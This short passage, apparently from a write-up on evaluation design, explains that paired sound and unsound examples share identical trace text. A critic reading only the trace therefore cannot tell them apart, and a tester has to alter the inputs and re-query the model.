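The two sound examples contain the same text, and so do the two unsound ones, so a critic that reads only the trace has to give both examples in each pair the same verdict. To tell the examples in a pair apart, a tester has to remove trial B, change the figure in trial A or delete the user's remark, then ask the model again.
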